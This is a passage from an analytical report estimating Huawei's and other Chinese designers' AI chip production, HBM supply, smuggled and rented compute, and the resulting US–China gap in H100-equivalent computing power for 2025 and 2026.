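The following arithmetic reproduces the stockpile figure. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025 Huawei had made roughly 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight, or about 6.1 million stacks in all. At an 80% packaging yield, it must have used about 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 350,000 eight-stack packages, of which 280,000 would work. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because smuggled HBM was used in place of part of the stockpile in 2025.

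The 280,000 figure is a small difference between two large estimates, so a modest error in either changes it greatly. It falls to 150,000 chips if Huawei got 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, and rises to 410,000 if Huawei got 90%.

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM are also in doubt. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in January that technical barriers and pressure to use Chinese equipment were delaying CXMT's mass production. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese maker had yet reached volume production, although Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source. Epoch AI's estimate implies that about a million Chinese stacks went into finished chips during the year. If Downing is right, either the true number of chips is lower or some of the memory came from a supplier that outsiders haven't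 identified.

Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. The match supports the total less than it seems to, because half of the total comes from a reported plan rather than an independent calculation.

SMIC's capacity is a separate check on the total. With 80% packaging yield and 50 good dies per wafer, the 1.07 million 950s would take about 4,500 wafers a month. The 430,000 910Cs would take more than 6,000 if SMIC made their dies. Together they would use about a quarter of the 45,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues estimate for the end of 2025. Even if the 950's yield were a third as high, the 950s would need about 13,000 wafers a month. Huawei could therefore probably get enough dies for 1.5 million chips, provided that phone chips and other designers' orders didn't take up too much of SMIC's capacity.

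### Why estimates for 2025 ran from 200,000 to 805,000

Published estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differed fourfold. The lowest came from the US Commerce Department. Jeffrey Kessler, its under secretary in charge of export controls, testified on 12 June 2025 that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). The House of Representatives published the hearing as *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025).

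According to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, Representative Bill Huizenga asked Kessler whether the 200,000 figure, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already used, was the government's formal estimate and whether it covered only Huawei's AI chips or all Chinese ones. Kessler answered that Huawei's "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" Ascends. He also warned Congress not to take too much comfort from this, because China was catching up quickly.

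The description of the 200,000 figure changed as others repeated it. TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg, applies Lutnick's version to advanced chips such as those for AI training or smartphones. That can't be right for smartphones, since Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. In July, a letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP turned Kessler's upper limit into "about 200,000". In August, another letter from the committee gave the number as what Huawei could "indigenously manufacture", which would exclude chips with dies from TSMC. It compared that figure with the 14 million AI chips it said American companies were deploying, a ratio of 70 to one, but Nvidia sold about 4.5 million chips that year, according to Epoch AI.

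Press reports based on people close to Huawei gave higher numbers. In February 2025 the Financial Times, as TrendForce summarises it, described a plan for 400,000 chips, made up of 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs. By June the Wall Street Journal had reported more than 800,000 deliveries of the two models. In September, Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* put 2025 production at about 300,000 910Cs, including 100,000 for Huawei's own cloud and possibly some state-linked projects. That month Patel and colleagues estimated 805,000 Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs.

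| Source | Number for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | At or below 200,000 | Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips |
| Financial Times, in TrendForce | 400,000 | Planned 910Bs and 910Cs |
| Bloomberg | 300,000 | 910Cs only |
| Bloomberg | Up to 1 million | Dies, including those in inventory |
| Wall Street Journal, in TrendForce | Over 800,000 | Expected deliveries of 910Bs and 910Cs |
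| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | All Ascends, whoever made the dies |

Part of the spread comes from counting different products. Bloomberg's 300,000 910Cs contain 600,000 of its one million dies. If the other 400,000 went into 910Bs, which have one die each, Huawei's total would be as high as 700,000 chips. The 2026 plan that Bloomberg describes has a headline total of 1.6 million dies but only 700,000 chips, made up of 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new four-die chip.

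McGuire's summary of the SemiAnalysis estimate seems to combine two different years. It gives 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. The die count fits Patel and colleagues' estimate for that year, but they estimated 805,000 finished chips, made up of 653,000 910Cs and 152,000 910Bs, which would contain 1.46 million dies. The figure of 200,000 to 300,000 is much closer to the number of chips they expected Chinese HBM to support in 2026, after the foreign memory had run out.

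The largest source of disagreement is probably the dies that TSMC made. Huawei got them through a company called Sophgo, which concealed the real customer. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million dies, suitable for either the 910B or the 910C. The December letter from the House committee calls them nearly three million "chips", but each 910C uses two dies, so they would make only about 1.45 million 910Cs.

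These dies could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei made in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate 507,000 Ascends for 2024, mostly 910Bs, which would need at most about 760,000 dies. Adding 1.46 million dies for 2025 gives 2.2 million, or about 2.8 million after allowing for an 80% packaging yield. Huawei could therefore have shipped 805,000 chips in 2025 even if SMIC had made very few dies. McGuire says TSMC may have made most or all of the 910Bs and 910Cs.

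If the official figure meant chips with dies made in China, it could have been roughly right. To make 200,000 910Cs, SMIC would need 400,000 good dies, or about 500,000 with packaging losses. At 14 good dies per wafer, that takes around 3,000 wafers a month, less than a tenth of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity. But Patel and colleagues call the 200,000 figure far off and estimate that SMIC alone would make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. Elsewhere they say that Huawei could have finished 1,175,000 Ascends with enough HBM, which fits their die estimate if about 80% of packages worked.

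After the year ended, the market-research firm IDC estimated that Huawei had shipped about 812,000 chips, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. That is within 1% of Patel and colleagues' estimate. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* describes the IDC data as shipments of accelerator cards in China. IDC's figure is good evidence that Huawei delivered about 800,000 chips and that 200,000 was far too low an estimate of deliveries. It can't be used to determine how many dies SMIC made, because it counts cards with TSMC dies as well as cards with SMIC dies. It may also not be fully independent, since market researchers often rely on the same suppliers and customers as other analysts.

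Six months after Kessler's testimony, American officials were using a much larger number. The House committee's December letter cites a Bloomberg report that officials considered estimates that Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026 when they decided to allow H200 sales. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could supply enough dies for over five million in 2026 if HBM were plentiful, but expected only about 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. The officials' estimate may therefore have described how many dies could be made, when dies were no longer the scarcest input.

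### How much each kind of evidence can show

Teardowns are the most direct evidence of who made a chip's parts. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC dies and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix in multiple samples of Huawei's 910C. According to Notebookcheck, TSMC replied that the die was the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that TSMC had since stopped making and selling such chips. The reply supports the view that Huawei was using up a stockpile, but TSMC had an obvious interest in saying it had stopped.

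A few samples can't establish what share of 910Cs have TSMC dies. If TechInsights had picked five 910Cs at random and found TSMC dies in all of them, the share could still be as low as about 55%, because a share that low would give the same result about one time in 20. Real samples also aren't random, since outsiders take whatever chips they can obtain.

Purchases of chipmaking equipment indicate future capacity. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent almost nothing on such equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer that year. But Chinese companies rushed to order years' worth of equipment before new controls took effect, so some of the machines may sit idle for a long time. Many machines can also be used for either older or newer processes. Equipment data are therefore better for checking whether a claimed expansion is possible than for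 counting this year's chips.

Epoch AI uses a similar signal for packaging, the quarterly sales to China reported by Besi, a Dutch company that makes machines for bonding dies together. Chinese buyers accounted for some 27% of Besi's revenue in early 2025 and for 45% by the last three months of that year. Epoch AI calls the signal noisy, and sales of bonding machines don't show whether the buyers are packaging AI chips or memory.

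Company filings are reliable but rarely cover AI chips. Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) reports that SMIC was using almost 94% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026. That figure is an average over all of SMIC's factories, and most of its business is in processes of 28 nm and older. It suggests that SMIC had little spare capacity overall, but it can't show how many advanced wafers became Ascend dies.

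Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled HBM depends heavily on assumptions added to company filings. Two distributors of Samsung products, which allegedly supplied HBM to China, publish their revenue every month. Epoch AI treats revenue above their normal level as payment for smuggled memory, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per GB and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. The resulting estimate of 80,000 chips corresponds to roughly $180 million of extra revenue, after accounting for packaging losses and other Chinese buyers. At $30 per GB, the same revenue would cover only 40,000 chips. Epoch AI calls $15 a very conservative price when it estimates what large-scale smuggling would cost. But a low price raises the estimate of how much memory was bought, so the true number of chips may well be lower. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative.

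Leaks are often the only source for the number an analyst most wants, but they usually describe plans. The Financial Times' figure of 400,000 for 2025 was a plan from early in the year, and Huawei shipped about twice as many. Leakers may also be biased, since people at Huawei may want to reassure customers and officials in Washington may want to show that export controls work. Bloomberg's figures also include dies in inventory and Huawei's internal yield forecasts. A leaked number deserves more trust if its parts add up, as they do for Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies, and if a source with different interests later confirms it.

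Most figures for SMIC's yield also come from leaks, and they vary widely. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield of Huawei's latest AI chips had risen from 20% to nearly 40% in a year, and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. In September, Bloomberg's sources still called yields underwhelming. Converting these figures to defect density makes them easier to compare. For a 665 mm² die, a 20% yield means about 0.24 defects per cm², close to the 0.26 in Epoch AI's example. A 40% yield means 0.14 defects per cm², and at that density about 83% of phone dies and 58% of the 950's dies would work.

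Sources may disagree partly because they define yield differently. If the 40% is the share of finished chips that work, and 80% of packages survive assembly, then half of the dies were good. If many of those chips contained TSMC dies, the figure is poor evidence of SMIC's yield. A yield measured on the 910C also can't be applied directly to the 950, which has smaller dies and is made on a newer process.

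The same wafers produce three times as many good dies at 60% yield as at 20%, so an estimate of what SMIC could supply should cover that whole range. Yield matters much less for estimating how many chips with HBM Huawei finished in 2026, because even at 20% SMIC could make more dies than Huawei had HBM for.

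## Adding up total compute

A count of finished chips gives an Ascend 950PR and an Nvidia B300 the same weight, although the B300 is several times faster. To compare total output, analysts multiply the number of chips of each model by the model's speed. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e):

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak rate ÷ the H100's peak rate), added up over all chip models

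Epoch AI uses the dense 8-bit rate, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100. An Ascend 950, at 1,000 trillion, counts as 0.51 H100e.

### The sum for 2026

Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production gives the following sum:

| Chip | Number | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 162,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 328,000 |
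| Total | 1,500,000 | 0.58 | 869,000 |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output at 880,000 H100e, and the small difference probably comes from rounding in the inputs. It puts Nvidia's 2026 output at 5.9 million chips, or 23 million H100e, which is about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei's. At the ends of Epoch AI's ranges that most favor Huawei, Nvidia's output is about 17 times as large, which puts Huawei at 6% of Nvidia.

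Nvidia's total compute is 26 times Huawei's because Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips and its average chip is 6.6 times as powerful (3.9 H100e against 0.59). If Huawei matched Nvidia's chip count without improving its chips, it would still be 6.6 times behind. The 6.6 is an average at 8 bits over everything each company ships, including Huawei's older 910C and Nvidia's newer Rubin. It is close to the B300's 6.75-fold lead over the 950DT at FP4 only by coincidence.

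McGuire reached a similar result in December 2025 from different assumptions. In his middle scenario for 2026, Huawei would make one million chips, half of them 910Cs and half 950s, and in his high scenario it would make two million. Using the weights above, those come to 0.63 million and 1.27 million H100e, and Epoch AI's figure falls between them.

### How much the unit matters

The H100e total depends on how the analyst treats chips that have no 8-bit mode. Epoch AI compares such chips with the H100 at 16 bits, so the 910C counts as 754 ÷ 989 = 0.76 H100e. This is fair for training at 16 bits but overstates the 910C's performance for answering users at 8 bits, where the H100 doubles its speed and the 910C gets no faster. For 8-bit work, the 910C counts as only 754 ÷ 1,979 = 0.38 H100e, which lowers Huawei's total to about 720,000 H100e and widens the gap to 32 times.

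Huawei's output compares better with Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth instead of computing speed. Epoch AI recounted output by bandwidth only for the 240,000 Huawei chips with Chinese-made HBM. Nvidia's output is nearly 200 times theirs in computing speed but 71 times in bandwidth. Those chips have the bandwidth of about 0.3 million H100s, which Epoch AI says is 1.4% of Nvidia's total, so Nvidia's total must be equal to about 21 million H100s.

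The same method works for all 1.5 million Ascends. The 950PR has a bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second, the 950DT 4.0 and the 910C 3.2. Multiplying each figure by the number of those chips, adding the results and dividing by the H100's 3.3 gives the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Nvidia's lead in total bandwidth is about 18 times. It would be smaller still if the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's chips, had HBM.

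A third adjustment is for utilisation. DeepSeek's reported test implies that the 910C had about four-fifths of the H100's utilisation, and Cunningham's training estimates imply between half and five-eighths. Huawei's own best results show no loss relative to Nvidia. A reasonable discount on Huawei's total therefore ranges from zero to a half.

| Way of counting 2026 output | Huawei (millions) | Nvidia (millions) | Nvidia ÷ Huawei |
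|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | 1.5 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| H100e, Epoch AI's method | 0.88 | 23 | 26 |
| H100e, with the 910C rated at 8 bits | 0.72 | 23 | 32 |
| Memory bandwidth, in H100s | 1.2 | 21 | 18 |
| H100e after the utilisation discount | 0.44 to 0.88 | 23 | 26 to 52 |

An analyst shouldn't apply the utilisation discount to the bandwidth count. Waiting for memory is one of the main reasons for low utilisation, so applying the discount would count the same loss twice.

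### Other designers

Both countries have chip designers besides Huawei and Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria's attempt to count every AI chip available to China, lists nine other Chinese designers whose chips have published specifications. The largest is Alibaba's T-Head. Together the nine had sold about 1.2 million chips, nearly as many as Huawei's 1.25 million Ascends. But their chips are much weaker and add up to only 204,000 H100e, against Huawei's 701,000. Epoch AI similarly assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of domestic production. If that holds in 2026, all Chinese designers together will produce about 1.1 million H100e.

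Comparing only Nvidia with Huawei leaves out more on the American side than on the Chinese side. Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres, and AMD sells chips that compete with Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's make up much of the rest. If Nvidia's share of 2026 output is between 60% and 70%, the total for all designers would be 33 to 38 million H100e. American designers' output would then be 30 to 35 times that of Chinese designers, a wider gap than the one between Nvidia and Huawei.

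### From yearly output to installed stock

Developers train and run models on all the chips they have, including those from earlier years and from abroad. The accounting is:

stock in the country = earlier stock + domestic output + legal imports + smuggled chips − retired chips

compute available to users = stock in the country + chips rented abroad − chips rented to foreigners

Estimates for China at about the end of 2025 are as follows:

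| Channel | Middle estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Company reports, estimates of Ascend sales |
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Sellers' financial filings |
| Smuggled, ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Simulation from reported cases |
| Smuggled, Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Simulation from indictments and black-market reporting |
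| Rented abroad, ChinaTalk | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Known sites, scaled up for unknown ones |

Zakaria's estimates for the four channels add up to 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1.8 million of the 2.8 million is inside China. Epoch AI's figures imply a similar stock there, almost 1.9 million. It puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100e, and it describes 300,000 H100e as a quarter of what China had legally imported or made, which implies another 1.2 million. Zakaria took the numbers for legal imports and Huawei's chips from Epoch AI, so the agreement between the two totals is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

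Legal imports are the best-documented channel because the sellers are public companies. Before American rules restricted sales in October 2022, Chinese customers bought about 198,000 Nvidia A100s. They then bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s, versions with slower links between chips, until the United States restricted those a year later. China also bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. Each counts as 0.15 H100e, so together they add only 224,000 H100e to the total. H100e is most misleading for these chips, because the H20 has unusually high memory bandwidth for its speed and Zakaria considers it arguably better than the H100 at answering users.

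Zakaria does not subtract retired chips. This matters little for now, because even if every A100, A800 and AMD chip of the same age had already failed, the stock inside China would fall by only about 100,000 H100e, or 6%. Retirement will matter more if China's purchases slow, since old chips would then be a larger share of the stock.

The delay between delivery and use matters more, especially for the United States. Epoch AI mostly counts a chip when its seller records the revenue, which can happen when the chip reaches a server maker. After the finished hardware arrives, installing it can take weeks or months. If the stock grows 3.3 times a year, a three-month delay makes the delivered total about 35% higher than the operating total. The error is larger for the country whose stock grows faster.

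### Smuggled chips

No one records smuggling directly, so researchers scale up from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) does this from both ends of the trade. At the export end, it counts about 157,000 chips (282,000 H100e) that were publicly alleged to have left the legal supply chain. Nearly 90% of this total comes from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

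Epoch AI then lowers the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, and raises it to account for undetected cases. It assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with 25% as the middle value. The resulting estimate is about 530,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's Chinese-end estimate multiplies the number of black-market dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. This gives about 700,000 H100e. Averaging the export-end and Chinese-end simulations gives 660,000, and the table shows the wide range around that figure. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone could change the export-end estimate eightfold.

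New evidence can change these estimates quickly. Zakaria's middle estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the news of the Supermicro case. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 is higher, at 480,000, mainly because it assumes that about half the chips smuggled that year were Nvidia's newer Blackwells.

The estimates are also not independent. Zakaria's starts from a figure of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the same researchers' method. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) supports the scale by citing separate reports from six news outlets, which together describe tens to hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips that year. Zakaria counts each of the 140,000 as a full H100. Epoch AI's reconstruction of the CNAS estimate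 assumes that about a third were older, weaker chips, so it comes to 103,000 H100e.

Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't rely on journalists or prosecutors. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a page collecting its research, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the value per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. This one route would then account for over a quarter of Epoch AI's total, though differences in how the two countries classify goods could explain part of the mismatch.

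### Rented chips

Chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries are the largest and least certain item in Zakaria's count. He assigned a range to each known site, then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered sites. The most important known site is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. The four largest American cloud companies declined to tell him what share of their computing power serves Chinese customers.

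*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* takes the opposite approach. It starts from the 16 million H100e that American cloud companies hold and estimates that between 670,000 and 9 million could be left for Chinese customers after American AI developers have rented theirs. Zakaria's range is much narrower only because he assumes that the unknown sites resemble the known ones.

Adding rented chips to smuggled ones also risks counting some chips twice. Megaspeed's missing chips, for example, might be in China or might still be in Malaysia serving Chinese customers, so they could be included in both totals.

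Zakaria doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating over long distances. But a run that stays inside one foreign data centre doesn't need a fast link to China. Legal restrictions, such as the licence requirement that the United States introduced in November 2026, are probably a greater obstacle.

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino checks the total by estimating how much computing power China's AI developers would need for the models they train and the users they serve. He also got 2.8 million H100e, and he and Zakaria didn't share their numbers until both had finished. But Corvino admits to more guesswork than Zakaria and says that their errors may have cancelled out.

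### The American stock, and the gap in 2025 and 2026

Estimates of American computing power start from chip sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* describes how its researchers divide estimated total sales among the main buyers. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a world total above 15 million H100e in January 2026, and Epoch AI later estimated it at about 20 million. Epoch AI attributes 71% of the stock at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100e, to five American companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The 16 million figure in the study of cloud rentals covers a somewhat wider group.

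Other methods give similar shares. Patel and colleagues put the US share of the world's deployed computing power above 70% in September 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which adds up known clusters instead of chip sales, found a 75% share for the United States and 15% for China. A cluster count depends on which sites become public, so it is better evidence about large installations than about national totals.

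At the end of 2025, American companies owned 14 to 16 million H100e and China had about 1.8 million inside its borders, a ratio of roughly eight to one. If Chinese companies rented another million from American providers, the ratio of computing power in use was about five to one. China's share of the world's 20 million H100e was 7% counting only Chinese-made chips and legal imports, 9% after adding smuggled chips, and 14% after also adding rented ones.

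The gap in stock widened in 2026. Nvidia's output for the year, 23 million H100e, exceeds the world's entire stock at the end of 2025. Output from all designers, including Nvidia, would add 33 to 38 million and bring the world total to 53 to 58 million. If the five largest American owners kept their 71% share, they would have about 40 million. China would have about 2.9 million inside its borders if it added only its own output, and about 3.4 million if smuggling continued at the rate Epoch AI estimated for 2025. The five American owners would therefore have 12 to 14 times as much as China. These figures are rough because they count deliveries and assume that legal imports were negligible.

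### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes figures for "intelligent computing capacity", meaning the capacity of AI chips, in EFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations per second). The state news agency Xinhua (2026) labels the June 2026 total FP16. *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026) gives the same label to the National Data Administration's total for the end of 2025. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at FP16, so one EFLOPS equals about 1,011 H100e.

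| Date | Official total (EFLOPS, FP16) | In H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 or 2,400 | 2.21 or 2.43 million |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 2.62 million |

Someone who mistook the September figure for an 8-bit total would convert it to 1.3 million H100e, half the correct number. The June 2025 and September 2026 figures in the table have no precision label and are assumed to use FP16 like the others.

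The announcements don't specify which chips they count. They describe facilities in China, so they should leave out chips rented abroad, but it is unclear whether operators report smuggled chips. The official total for the end of 2025, 1.61 million H100e, falls between Zakaria's count without smuggled chips (1.37 million) and his count with them (1.82 million), so it doesn't settle whether they are included.

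Recent growth also fits the bottom-up estimates. The official total rose by about 1.0 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026. Chinese designers would supply about 0.8 million in nine months at Epoch AI's estimated rate, and smuggling at the 2025 rate would add 0.36 million.

Growth in late 2025 is harder to explain. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing expected to top 90 pct of total computing capacity* (2026) reports a total of 2,592 EFLOPS, 146% more than a year earlier, so the total in September 2025 was about 1,054 EFLOPS. It would then have risen by 536 EFLOPS in the next three months. All the Ascend chips Huawei shipped in 2025 total only about 550 EFLOPS at FP16. Operators may have switched on chips that had been in storage, but a change in who collected the data or what they counted seems at least as likely.

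Official figures also differ. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology gave 2,185 EFLOPS for June 2026, while the head of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2,400 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). It is therefore safest to calculate growth rates from a single body's series. *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025) gives the ministry's figure for June 2025 as 788 EFLOPS, which is consistent with the ministry's later statement that capacity grew 177% in a year.

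The official capacity figure for the end of 2025 was 53% higher than a private forecast. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had expected 1,037 EFLOPS in 2025, up from an estimated 725 in 2024, according to an earlier article by Gu.

The government also publishes a utilisation rate, which was 71.4% for computing facilities nationwide in June 2026, according to People's Daily's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026). The rate probably measures how much of the capacity is occupied, and it covers more than AI chips. It can't be the share of peak speed that chips reach on real work, which was about 30% in Huawei's own tuned training run. Multiplying the official total by 71.4% would therefore not give effective compute.

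The official total also helps interpret Wu Hequan's claim that China has 21% of global computing capacity. China had 1.61 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 8% of the world's AI total, so his figure must include ordinary computing or use another method.

### Spending and electricity

Company accounts are another check on the bottom-up count. Epoch AI's methodology for chip ownership uses capital spending to test analysts' estimates of who buys Nvidia's chips. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have taken a falling part of Meta's fast-growing budget, which seemed unlikely in an AI boom. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. The method works less well for Amazon, whose capital spending includes warehouses, and for Google, which spends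 heavily on its own chips.

McGuire found that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, close to the eight-to-one ratio in installed stock. Spending probably understates the gap in new computing power, because Chinese buyers of domestic chips get fewer operations per dollar. Capital spending also normally excludes rent for foreign data centres, which companies record as a running cost.

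Electricity is a rougher measure of total compute. A data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so dividing a site's total power by the rated power of one chip overestimates the number of chips by a factor of two. Power per unit of compute also varies by chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100e. Huawei's CloudMatrix, which uses 910Cs, needs about 1.9 kilowatts per H100e, so a gigawatt in a Chinese data centre filled with 910Cs provides only about 60% as much computing power as a gigawatt at OpenAI.

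Announced power can also far exceed what installed chips use. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that the contracted scale of China Mobile's AI data centres exceeds 7 gigawatts. Filled with 910Cs, they would hold about 3.7 million H100e, more than the official total for the whole country, so most of that capacity can't yet be running AI chips.

### Who holds the compute

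The size of the largest model a country can train depends on how many chips one developer can put into a single run. The number of operations in a run is:

operations = H100e × 989 trillion per second × utilisation × seconds

If all 1.8 million H100e inside China were used to train one model for 90 days at 30% utilisation, they would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations. If 20 developers shared the chips equally, each would have 90,000 H100e and could perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in the same time. The national total would be the same, but the largest training run would be one-twentieth the size, and smaller still if some of the chips were used to serve users.

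China's computing power seems to be spread across many developers. Blablová and Rahman calculated in 2025 that Huawei's chips could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year. They judged the chips unlikely to produce leading models because dozens of developers shared them, much of the capacity went to answering users, and utilisation in large clusters had been poor.

*人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, says that pre-training a large general model requires a cluster of about 10,000 high-end chips. Centres with a few hundred petaflops or less (up to a few hundred H100e) can fine-tune small models or serve users. The report also says that utilisation varies widely between centres, especially those built by local governments and state companies. Scattered capacity therefore hampers China's training more than its ability to serve users.

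Xinhua counted 52 sites with more than 10,000 AI chips in September 2026, up from 42 in Gao's report for the end of 2025. If each of the 52 had exactly 10,000 Ascend 910Cs, together they would provide 392 EFLOPS, or 15% of the official total. Some are certainly larger, but the published count doesn't show by how much.

A few companies own most American computing power, but other companies often use it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so a table of owners shows almost nothing for either. Epoch AI finds that the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Even so, OpenAI alone had about as much at the end of 2025 as all of China, and it used roughly half of its own for research and training.

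The effect of chip imports also depends on how many companies share them. In McGuire's scenario, Nvidia sells three million H200s to China in 2026 and four companies split them equally. Each would get 750,000, nearly three times the number in the largest data centre operating when he wrote. The same chips spread over hundreds of buyers would add as much to the national total but wouldn't allow any one company to train a model on that scale.

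### Total compute as the single best measure

McGuire claims that total computing power is the best single metric of a country's ability to produce AI hardware. The case for this is strong, because a company can make up for weak chips by making more of them, or for low volume by making better ones, and only the total captures both. The total is also less affected by the choices that distort comparisons of single chips. Nvidia's lead over Huawei in total computing power ranges from 18 to 52 times depending on the unit, but it is large with every unit. Comparisons of individual chip specifications in 2026 range from a slight lead for Huawei in link speed to a lead of about seven times for Nvidia in arithmetic.

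One objection is that the total doesn't show the cause of the gap. Huawei's low output in 2026 comes mostly from a memory shortage, and a government that wanted to know which export control was working would have to look at dies, memory and chip design separately. Another is that how useful an H100e is depends on the task, as the H20 shows. Better memory or software could make a country's chips more useful without changing its total.

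The objections are stronger when people use production to judge a country's AI capability. China's domestic output in 2026 is 30 to 35 times smaller than that of American designers, but the gap in computing power in use was only about fivefold at the end of 2025, because China also imported, smuggled and rented chips. Even the computing power in use is only an upper limit on what China could devote to training its best model, and China would approach that limit only if the government pooled chips that now belong to many companies.

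## Turning a ratio into years and forecasting the gap

Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Officials and forecasters usually want to know how many years behind that puts Huawei, and whether it will catch up. Converting the ratio to years requires only one more number, the rate at which the leader's output has grown, but the choice of that rate can halve or double the answer.

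### From a ratio to a lag

If the leader's output grows by a factor of g each year, then t years ago it was smaller than today's by a factor of gᵗ. The lag is the value of t at which the leader's past output equals the follower's present output. At that point gᵗ equals the ratio between the two, so:

lag in years = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the Epoch AI study of October 2026, found that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold growth the lag is ln(26) ÷ ln(2.5), or 3.26 ÷ 0.92, which is about 3.6 years. At sixfold growth it is ln(26) ÷ ln(6), or 3.26 ÷ 1.79, which is about 1.8 years.

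The lag spans two periods with different growth rates, so neither rate alone gives the right answer. At 2.5-fold annual growth, Nvidia's 23 million H100e in 2026 implies 9.2 million in 2025 and 3.7 million in 2024. Going back from there at sixfold annual growth, it takes another 0.8 years to reach Huawei's 0.88 million. The lag is therefore about 2.8 years, assuming Nvidia's output grew at the same rate as the whole market's.

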